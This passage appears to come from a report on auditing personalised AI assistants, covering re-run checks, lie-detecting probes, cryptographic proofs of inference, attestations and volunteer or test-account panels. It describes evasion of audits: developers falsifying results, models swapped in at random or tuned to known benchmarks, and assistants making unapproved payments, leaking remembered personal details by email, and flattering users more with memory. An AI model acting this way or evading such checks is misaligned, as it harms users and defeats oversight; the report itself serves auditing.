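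Falsification is harder to catch when fewer results are false. If OpenAI falsifies only five of 200 results, 20 re-runs have a 41% chance of finding at least one, and the auditor needs about 70 re-runs to get back to 89%. This may not matter much for calibrating a safety margin, because five false results change the overall picture only slightly. But if the auditor is looking for one very dangerous result, falsifying that result alone defeats the test, and 20 re-runs have only a 10% chance of finding it.

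A re-run will not reproduce every answer. The summary of *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting on verifying AI development, explains that chips can get different results by adding the same numbers in a different order. One researcher there presented a prototype that deals with this. Without such a system, the auditor has to compare how often an action occurs in each run. If OpenAI reported no unapproved payments and the re-run finds 30, chance is not a plausible explanation. If OpenAI reported three and the re-run finds six, the difference could be chance, because two runs with the same underlying rate would put at least six of nine payments in the re-run about a quarter of the time.

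The auditor should also ask for re-runs within days, because a re-run needs a nearly identical version of the model. The Frontier Model Forum says that such a version and the full original procedure are often difficult to obtain. Its members usually have assessors repeat only tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. That makes sense for finding mistakes, but a developer could guess which tests assessors would choose, so a check against cheating should include some chosen at random.

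### How much access does an auditor need?

A supervised re-run requires someone inside the developer's systems. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), of Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, studied how well an auditor could do with less access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job on three tasks.

| | Fairness gap | Swapped answers | Lies |
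|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are a model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's real answer, or its answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each model |
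| Size of probe (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and a larger probe | Access to the model's internals | One hidden layer |

The researchers varied access, queries and computing together, using the probe's size to represent computing. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final output. The next level added the raw score behind that output or, for a language model, a summary of how probable its words were. Each further level added one hidden layer, a stage of the model's internal calculation, starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers ran every combination 64 times with different random choices and drew curves through combinations that performed equally well. These curves show where an auditor could make up for less access with more queries or computing.

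For the fairness gap, a larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain what the auditor needs, and the main limit is having too few of them.

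In the swapped-answer task, the dishonest developer returned the model's answer to a different input. The researchers chose that input so that the answer flipped between yes and no while the model's apparent confidence stayed about the same. They scored the probes by how often they would rate a random swapped answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

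Probes that saw only the final answer scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or how many queries they made. Averaged over the other settings, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. With all of this access, the average was about 0.69, which is still far from reliable.

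Access was decisive because a bare "no" doesn't reveal which input produced it. The probe would have to learn the whole model to spot a wrong answer from outputs alone. The layer nearest the input probably keeps information about the input that later layers lose. Goyal and colleagues also argue that a developer can easily flip an answer but would find it harder to fake many layers of internal values that lead to it.

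Access to one hidden layer raised the probes' lie-detection score by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Probes with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for probes with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.98. But with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie the probes had trained on to 0.67 on other kinds. More data usually made this worse, and so did more access for some kinds of lie.

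### Do these results apply to large adapted systems?

The payment test combines two of these tasks. One is estimating the rate of unapproved payments, which is an average over many outputs, like the fairness gap, so an auditor who trusts the runs mainly needs a lot of them. The other is checking that OpenAI ran the real dots, which is more like looking for swapped answers and requires evidence from inside the system.

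These numbers do not apply to large AI agents. Each classifier took five inputs and had fewer than 1,000 parameters, so the largest probes were over 100 times bigger than the models they audited. No auditor could build a probe larger than GPT-6 Astra. The classifiers also gave one-word answers, while an agent's run can contain pages of text and dozens of actions, so an outsider has much more to compare.

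An auditor can detect a substituted model from many answers together, even if a single answer is not enough. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified large models by which tools they chose to call. Its test caught every substitution among 630 pairs of models without looking inside any of them.

The lie detectors are a better guide to what might happen with dots, because they worked on models of up to 72 billion parameters. Their weak results on unfamiliar lies are discouraging, since every memory store is an unfamiliar setting. The researchers caution that their three tasks are only illustrations and that better methods might achieve more with the same resources. Some of their charts also show the best of 64 runs, chosen by their scores on the test data, which makes the probes look better than a real auditor could expect.

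Access to hidden layers would also create a privacy problem. When a dot reads its owner's memories, its internal values depend on them, so an auditor who sees those values might be able to work out some of the memories. The auditor needs evidence that depends on the internal values without revealing them.

### Can an outsider tell which model answered?

An auditor with an ordinary account can compare the model OpenAI tested with the one it serves. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study that used such tests on 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 gave answers statistically incompatible with those of the original weights.

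However, a mismatch does not prove cheating. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest companies also change a model's answers through undocumented settings and hidden instructions. Wang and colleagues still had a false alarm rate of 7% when a provider added its own instructions. Memories change a dot's behaviour in much the same way, so a genuine dot might look like a different model. The auditor could rule this out by comparing it with a copy that had the same memories, but the auditor's original problem was getting such a copy.

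A provider intent on cheating can also defeat these tests by substituting another model only at random intervals or by behaving differently on known benchmarks, according to work cited in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025).

### Proving that a model produced an answer

A cryptographic proof of inference shows that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, then converts the model to exact whole-number arithmetic, since ordinary rounding can vary from run to run. As the model answers, the developer records the intermediate values and builds the proof from them. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof without having the weights.

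Much of the proof shows that very large sums are correct. A method called sumcheck does this in rounds. In each round, the developer gives a small formula, the checker replies with a random number, and the number of remaining terms halves. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds, and a false total will almost certainly fail. In practice, a hash supplies the random numbers, so the two sides don't have to exchange messages back and forth. For functions that are awkward to write as sums, the developer proves that each result appears in a fixed table.

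Until recently these proofs were far too slow for large models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic tested on Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. Constantin's *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) reports that the only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's speed, proving 1,000 tokens takes about nine seconds of one chip's time.

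*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves every word of a reply, including the random choices made while generating it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how well a committed model performs on inputs that an auditor chooses.

| System | Largest model tested | Cost of proving | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, about 17 billion parameters active per token | 72 to 94 times the chip time of normal use | 17 seconds; 19 MB per proof |
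| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B and two Qwen3 models of similar size | 41 to 50 times the time of normal use; 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds or more on one processor core; 106 to 477 MiB |
| *zkLLMPoT* | A model with 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, covering only some operations | Under half a second |

At Sable's price, proving 3,000 runs of 4,096 tokens would cost $192 per dot, or $38,400 for 200 dots. Real dots would cost much more, because one run can involve many long requests and GPT-6 Astra is probably a far larger model. The auditor could reduce the cost by asking for proofs of only a random sample of runs, chosen after the developer has committed to all the answers.

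Both FlashProve and Sable have limitations that matter to an auditor. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the model's most likely next token, and Solberg notes that a truncated reply still passes as a shorter reply. Sable has no such gap, but its proofs reveal some information about the weights, and a secret model would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Its whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B also picks the same most likely token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. If OpenAI served customers an ordinary version of its model, Sable's proofs would apply to a slightly different one.

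Software errors are another risk. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve's security guarantees have machine-checked proofs, but that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match.

Because memories are part of the prompt, the auditor also needs proof, without seeing the memories, that the prompt contained those from the committed list. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, is working on proofs that keep prompts and hidden reasoning secret. Song's system took 450 seconds of chip time to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and part of the argument that the proof reveals nothing is unfinished.

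Fine-tuned models need extra work too. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to a model, so committing separately to 1,000 customers' fine-tuned versions would take one chip about 27 days. In Case B, the auditor might also want proof that the insurer's model learned only from the letters the insurer declared. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving a 1,000-step training run would take roughly 34 to 69 hours.

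Methods that need less computation than a full proof give weaker assurance. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves a compact fingerprint of a model's internal values as it answers. Somebody with the weights can later rerun the model and check whether the fingerprint matches. Leaving out a dot's memories would change these values, so an embedded assessor with access to the model and the frozen state could detect the omission this way. *TensorCommitments* (2026) uses commitments and adds about 1% to the time a 13-billion-parameter model takes to answer. For a large model like GPT-6 Astra, such methods are probably more practical than a full proof of every run.

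None of these methods shows that the test itself was good. A proof could be valid even if the model had seen the question in training or recognised that it was being tested.

### What a signed statement adds

OpenAI could also sign an attestation that it used the auditor's sample, ran the test as instructed and reported every result. This takes almost no effort and can cover facts that no hash records, such as whether staff rehearsed the test on another system. The attestation's reliability depends on the signer's honesty and knowledge.

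European law already uses signed statements of this kind. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, describe the declaration of conformity that the AI Act requires before a company sells a high-risk system. They also report that outsiders tend not to find companies' internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

Financial reporting shows how penalties can make a signature easier to trust. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to personally certify their financial reports. Knowingly certifying a false report can bring up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if done wilfully.

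Prosecutors still have to prove that the executive knew the accounts were false. Richard Scrushy of the healthcare company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. Accountants therefore also seek evidence from outside the company, for example by asking banks to confirm its balances. These checks can also fail. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 over €1.9 billion missing from its accounts, after its auditor had approved its books for years.

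A false statement about an adapted instance would usually carry lighter penalties. If OpenAI misled an auditor under a private contract, the auditor could sue for breach. The European Commission can fine a developer for misleading answers to its formal requests. California's SB 53 bans materially false statements only about catastrophic risk and a developer's own safety framework. Neither rule clearly covers a false report to a private auditor about unapproved invoices.

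Penalties and re-runs work better together. Suppose a developer would gain $10 million by hiding bad results. If 20 re-runs give the auditor an 89% chance of catching the deception, a penalty of just over $11 million makes it unprofitable. If the developer falsifies only five results and the chance falls to 41%, the penalty must exceed $24 million.

An attestation is least useful when the developer has not tested for the problem. "We know of no dot that makes payments without approval" is true if nobody has ever tested a dot. Heavy penalties for false attestations could discourage testing, because an executive who never orders a test cannot knowingly lie about the result. The Frontier Model Forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common errors in safety arguments.

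Sarbanes-Oxley deals with part of this problem by making executives certify that they have recently evaluated the company's controls. An AI law could similarly require developers to run a particular test and sign a description of it, including the dates, the model version, the number of instances tested, any excluded, and all the results. If the test found no unapproved payments by any of 200 randomly chosen dots, the developer could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.5% of dots would have failed the same test.

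## Could volunteers or test accounts supply realistic instances?

A signed description of OpenAI's tests still comes from OpenAI, but auditors can get some adapted instances themselves by asking owners to lend theirs or by opening ordinary accounts and using them until the instances adapt. Emissions officials borrow cars in much the same way. Unlike a car, which runs without its manufacturer, a dot runs only on OpenAI's systems.

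### What owners can take out of an assistant

Two rights in the GDPR help an owner who is willing to share data. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Article 20 entitles them to receive the data they provided, in a machine-readable format, and to pass it on. Article 20 probably leaves out whatever an assistant has inferred about its user, so an owner who wants to share the assistant's memories has to rely mainly on Article 15. When volunteers request their own data and give it to a study, researchers call it data donation.

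Companies don't always answer access requests promptly or fully. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), someone asked OpenAI for their data in June 2023, complained to the Dutch regulator about the answer, and received a copy in October 2024. The privacy group noyb found that companies had ignored or inadequately answered 83.5% of the access requests it reviewed, according to Digital Watch's *NOYB highlights access request failures*.

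The right may also become narrower. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR that, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026), would let companies refuse, delay or charge for requests that people make for reasons other than data protection. Donating data to a safety study is one such reason. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's privacy authorities want refusals to depend on "abusive intention", which would protect most volunteers. Member states agreed on their negotiating position in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the law has not yet changed.

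The main assistants have export buttons, which are much quicker than a formal request. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes a ZIP file of the user's chats and other account data, which can take up to seven days to arrive. The export can't recover deleted chats. Employees with Business or Enterprise accounts have no export button and must ask the workspace's owner, so they can't donate their chats without their employer's help. Claude's export contains conversations and account data but not the original files the user uploaded, according to Anthropic's *Export your Claude data*. Portable AI Memory, which develops a memory format, also found a file of memories in a real Claude export, according to its *Anthropic / Claude*.

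### Can a tester rebuild an instance from an export?

An export shows what a user told an assistant, but the developer doesn't offer a way to recreate the assistant from it. OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* explains that a second account can use the file only as reference material in one chat. Memories, custom instructions and settings don't transfer. Anthropic doesn't let users import an export into another personal account.

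Users can copy Claude's memories as text and paste them into a new account, but Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* calls this feature experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* says Gemini accepts whole chat histories from ChatGPT or Claude. An auditor could use this to set up a Gemini account with years of somebody's real conversations, but would learn little about how ChatGPT behaves with them. Google also uses imported chats to train its models, and it doesn't offer the feature in the EEA, Switzerland or Britain, so the woman in Dublin couldn't use it.

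A tester could try to recreate the missing memories from the chats. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched the chat logs in 80 volunteers' ChatGPT exports for traces of the tool that saves memories. They recovered 2,050 entries from 65 of the volunteers. Users had explicitly asked for only 4% of these entries.

The team then trained three open-weight models to write the same memories from the same chats. The best model's entries scored 0.70 for similarity to the real ones, where 1 means identical in meaning. The models were trained on only about 87 examples from five people, so more data might improve the results. But OpenAI has since replaced the list of separate notes with a summary that it keeps rewriting, which leaves fewer traces in the logs.

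### Testing an assistant in its owner's account

Volunteers can avoid the rebuilding problem by running the test themselves. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's temporary chats can read the user's existing memories but never add to them. Each temporary chat therefore starts without any trace of earlier ones, which is close to the resettable copy that a propensity test needs. Volunteers can also start an unpersonalised temporary chat, which ignores memories and custom instructions. Comparing the two kinds of chat on the same day and in the same account shows what adaptation has added.

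Suppose the woman in Dublin gives ChatGPT 300 short payment tasks, half with her memories and half without. At a minute each, they would take her five hours. The 150 runs with her memories would give her a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a behaviour that occurs in one run in 50. She would send the auditor only the number of unapproved payments in each mode, so nobody else would read about her former husband.

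The volunteer could make mistakes or alter an embarrassing result. Ordinary chats continue to change ChatGPT's memories of her, so she would have to stop using the account for anything else until the test was finished. A personalised temporary chat can also use her plugins, so she would need to disconnect her real mail and accounts and connect an imitation payment service. The test would cover ChatGPT with its memories of her, but not her dot, which works for days at a time and has its own computer.

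### Who volunteers?

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected the chat histories of 300 people they recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person could earn up to $12. On average, the participants had used ChatGPT for 714 days and held about 461 conversations, so researchers can obtain long histories this way.

The group did not resemble ChatGPT's users as a whole. It was 61% male, everyone had at least 100 conversations, and only four people were 65 or older. An auditor can give under-represented groups more weight, but four people are too few for that to work. Even if all four of their assistants passed a test, the failure rate among older users could still be as high as 53%.

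Many people also drop out. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues asked American students to use a study chatbot for two weeks. More than 500 people filled in the screening survey, and the team invited 80 of them. Fifty enrolled, and the team could use the results of 38, just under half of those invited. At that rate, a calibration sample of 299 needs about 630 invitations.

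People may refuse once they see what they would be giving away. In *Me Among Us* (2026), researchers let students explore their own calendar data before deciding whether to donate it, and 37.5% declined. A year of assistant memories is usually more revealing than a calendar.

Refusals matter because the calibration calculation assumes a random sample. Suppose 40% of owners agree to take part, and none of the 299 volunteers' instances gains more than the allowance. The auditor can be confident that fewer than 1% of instances exceed it among people who volunteer. But if 5% of instances exceed it among the 60% who refuse, the overall rate is at least 3%. The developer could help by inviting accounts at random and reporting whether volunteers and refusers differ in features it already records, such as account age or the number of connected apps.

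### Do real histories matter?

Jain and colleagues provide evidence that they do. They gave several models questions from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and measured how readily each model took the user's side. They compared the models' answers when given no history, invented conversations, the volunteers' real conversations, and memory profiles built from the real conversations.

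Agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 with the memory profiles. Gemini's agreement rose by only 9% with invented conversations. Llama 4 Scout's rose by 15% with invented conversations and 25% with real ones. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with real conversations or memory profiles.

An auditor using only invented conversations would have underestimated the effect on Gemini and Llama. The Gemini comparison is not quite fair, however, because a memory profile is a short summary and the invented material was full conversations. The study also measured flattery rather than dangerous actions, and its histories covered only two weeks.

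### Designing a consented panel

A consented panel is a group of users who agree to have their instances tested. Some panels would use the owner's account, as in the Dublin example. Others would need a copy of the instance because the auditor wants thousands of runs or has to test a dot. In Case A, only the developer can make that copy.

Volunteers should know who will run the test, what the auditor will keep, and when the auditor will delete the rest. They should also look through their data before deciding, as the students did. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) describes CANDOR, a system that lets people choose which kinds of data and which dates to donate. CANDOR records these choices so researchers can tell withheld data from data that never existed. Testers need this record because leaving out a memory may change how the instance behaves.

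Jain's volunteers deleted only 14 of roughly 3,400 queries, but they knew from the start that researchers would see the chats and had probably kept private matters out of them. People who have talked to an assistant for two years without that warning would probably delete much more.

Software on the volunteer's own computer can filter the data before it leaves. For example, Epoch AI, a research group, has an upload page that extracts the conversations from a ChatGPT export in the browser and sends only those. Similar software could replace the people mentioned in a volunteer's saved memories with invented ones. *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024) describes a tool that gives researchers an anonymised copy of the WhatsApp threads a donor chooses. Facts about other people's health would still need particular care.

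The auditor also has to decide in advance what to do about a dangerous result. Suppose a volunteer works in computer security, and her notes make her dot far better than the base model at breaking into networks. The auditor should stop the runs, store the transcripts securely and tell her. It should also tell the developer what kind of ability it found and how large the gain was, but not whose dot it was. If OpenAI could close accounts because of panel results, specialists would not join, and their instances are the ones most worth testing. The agreement could make an exception for evidence that someone plans to cause harm. The auditor shouldn't promise complete secrecy, since a court can order a company to hand over records.

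Payment should cover people's time and not depend on the result. Jain's team paid $75 for about five hours, so 299 volunteers would cost around $22,000 at that rate. Higher payments might attract people who open new accounts for the money. Karnam's requirement of 100 conversations and 90 days of activity makes this harder. *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026), a Swiss study of chatbot users, checked browser details to block repeat participants.

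Volunteers should be able to leave at any time, and the auditor should then delete their copies. WhatsApp Explorer stops collecting new messages after two months even if the donor forgets about it. If volunteers can see their scores before deciding whether to leave, the worst results may drop out of the audit, so the auditor should publish how many people withdrew and whether they had seen their scores.

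### Growing instances from invented users

Test accounts avoid most of these problems because the user doesn't exist. *FORGETMENOT* used such accounts to find out what five commercial assistants remember. The study invented two people, each with 83 personal details ranging from a home address to a history of gambling. It gave these details unusual values, so an assistant that answered correctly had probably remembered the answer rather than guessed it.

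A language model wrote about 13 conversations for each invented person, in which the person mentioned the details naturally while asking for help with something else. The researchers entered these through the assistants' ordinary websites. They then deleted the chats but kept the memories, looked at each assistant's memory page, and asked it what it remembered, first in general and then about one detail at a time. The project ran about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026.

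| Assistant | Details stored, out of 83 | Details on the memory page | Stored but not on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67 | 33 | 34 |
| Replika | 49 | 32 | 17 |
| Copilot | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| Gemini | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude | 26 | 21 | 5 |

A volunteer who checks ChatGPT's memory page before agreeing to join a panel may see only half of what ChatGPT has stored about them.

Small differences in use also changed what an assistant stored. When the invented users pasted text containing phrases such as "remember this", Copilot stored 54 details and Claude stored 39. An auditor whose invented users never paste an email could end up with an unusually small memory store.

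Deleting memories didn't always work. After the researchers had deleted everything they could and waited 48 hours, ChatGPT still answered about 27% of direct questions about the details correctly. Gemini and Claude answered almost none correctly. The wait may have been too short, since OpenAI allows up to 30 days to delete some of this information. An auditor should still open a new account for each invented user, because details from one user might affect the next test.

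*FORGETMENOT* also gave Gemini access to email and used prompts that might draw out its memories. Gemini sent 59 of the 83 details to an outside address at least once, although the current conversation had not mentioned them. An auditor could use an imitation shop or bank to test for unapproved payments in the same way.

### What an invented user leaves out

Test accounts run the developer's own memory software, safeguards and model, which a tester can't get from an export, but they are worse at imitating a real user's history. Thirteen conversations are about 3% of the average for Karnam's volunteers. When a model writes both sides of a conversation, the simulated users will also be tidier than real people and have only the quirks that someone thought to include.

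Some changes also take time. ChatGPT revises its memories as events pass, so an auditor can't reproduce a year of use in an afternoon. Running 50 paid accounts for a year at an assumed $20 a month would cost $12,000 in subscriptions, and someone would have to keep the invented users' lives consistent. Auditors should start building up test accounts well before they need them.

Volunteers could make test accounts more realistic. With their permission, an auditor could replay their old messages in a new account, where the real memory software would build a store of memories from them. The model's replies would differ from the original ones, so the later messages might not fit the conversation, but a volunteer's life would still be more varied than one written by a model.

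Neither volunteers nor test accounts cover businesses well. An auditor can open a company account but cannot recreate ten years of insurance claims or a bank's internal systems.

### The developer can still close the account

Auditors who use ordinary accounts depend on the developer's tolerance. The *FORGETMENOT* team had to log in by hand and solve CAPTCHAs. It dropped Grok because bot detection blocked its software, and Mistral's assistant because free users could send only about 25 messages a day. It also dropped Meta's and Perplexity's assistants because the companies removed long-term memory from them during the project.

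OpenAI's consumer terms prohibit sharing an account and automatically extracting output. An auditor who borrows a volunteer's password or runs a script in her account could therefore cause her to lose the account. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension let volunteers donate the political adverts they saw. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy.

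Legal risk has decreased somewhat in the United States. In a 2020 case about researchers who wanted to create fake accounts to study discrimination, a federal court ruled that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the main computer-hacking law. But a company can still sue for breach of contract.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that AI companies voluntarily commit not to take legal action against researchers, or close their accounts, for good-faith safety research that follows established rules for disclosing flaws. Under the proposal, companies could not be the sole judges of good faith, as the wording of Anthropic's and Meta's protections allowed at the time.

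Developers can reasonably refuse to take an account holder's word that they are a researcher, because criminals would make the same claim. An auditor could register its test accounts with a neutral organisation before using them. If the developer closed one, the organisation could confirm that it belonged to a real study. The developer wouldn't know about the accounts in advance, so it couldn't give them special treatment.

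The developer can also change the model during a test without telling anyone. To allow for this, the auditor should test accounts with no memories at the same time. If unapproved payments rise from 2% to 6% in the adapted accounts and from 1% to 5% in those without memories, the developer has probably changed the model, and memory still adds one percentage point.

### What are the two routes good for?

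Volunteers and test accounts are most useful for calibrating a safety margin. Test accounts are cheap enough to rerun after every major update, and a smaller panel of volunteers can show whether the accounts' invented users give realistic results. If the volunteers' instances gain twice as much as the test accounts' instances, the auditor should widen the margin.

Volunteers and test accounts are both poor at finding rare outliers. A random panel of 300 volunteers has a 3% chance of including an instance of a type that occurs once in 10,000. An auditor can build an extreme test account, for example by filling its memory with public reports of software flaws. This would show how capable such an instance could become, but not whether any user has one.

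After an incident, an account owner who wants to know what went wrong can help testers a great deal. ChatGPT sometimes lists the chats and memories behind an answer, and some plans keep earlier versions of saved memories. The owner should record these quickly and not rely on a shared link, which omits the list. Testers can then put the same memories in a test account to see whether the mistake recurs.

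Test accounts are also good for checking a developer's claims, because the auditor controls what goes into them. Dash and colleagues checked OpenAI's policy that ChatGPT should not save sensitive details unless the user asks. They found health, religion or similar information in 7% of the saved memories, although a language model classified the memories and agreed with human reviewers only 74% of the time. With an invented user, the auditor knows exactly which sensitive facts the assistant received and whether anyone asked it to remember them.
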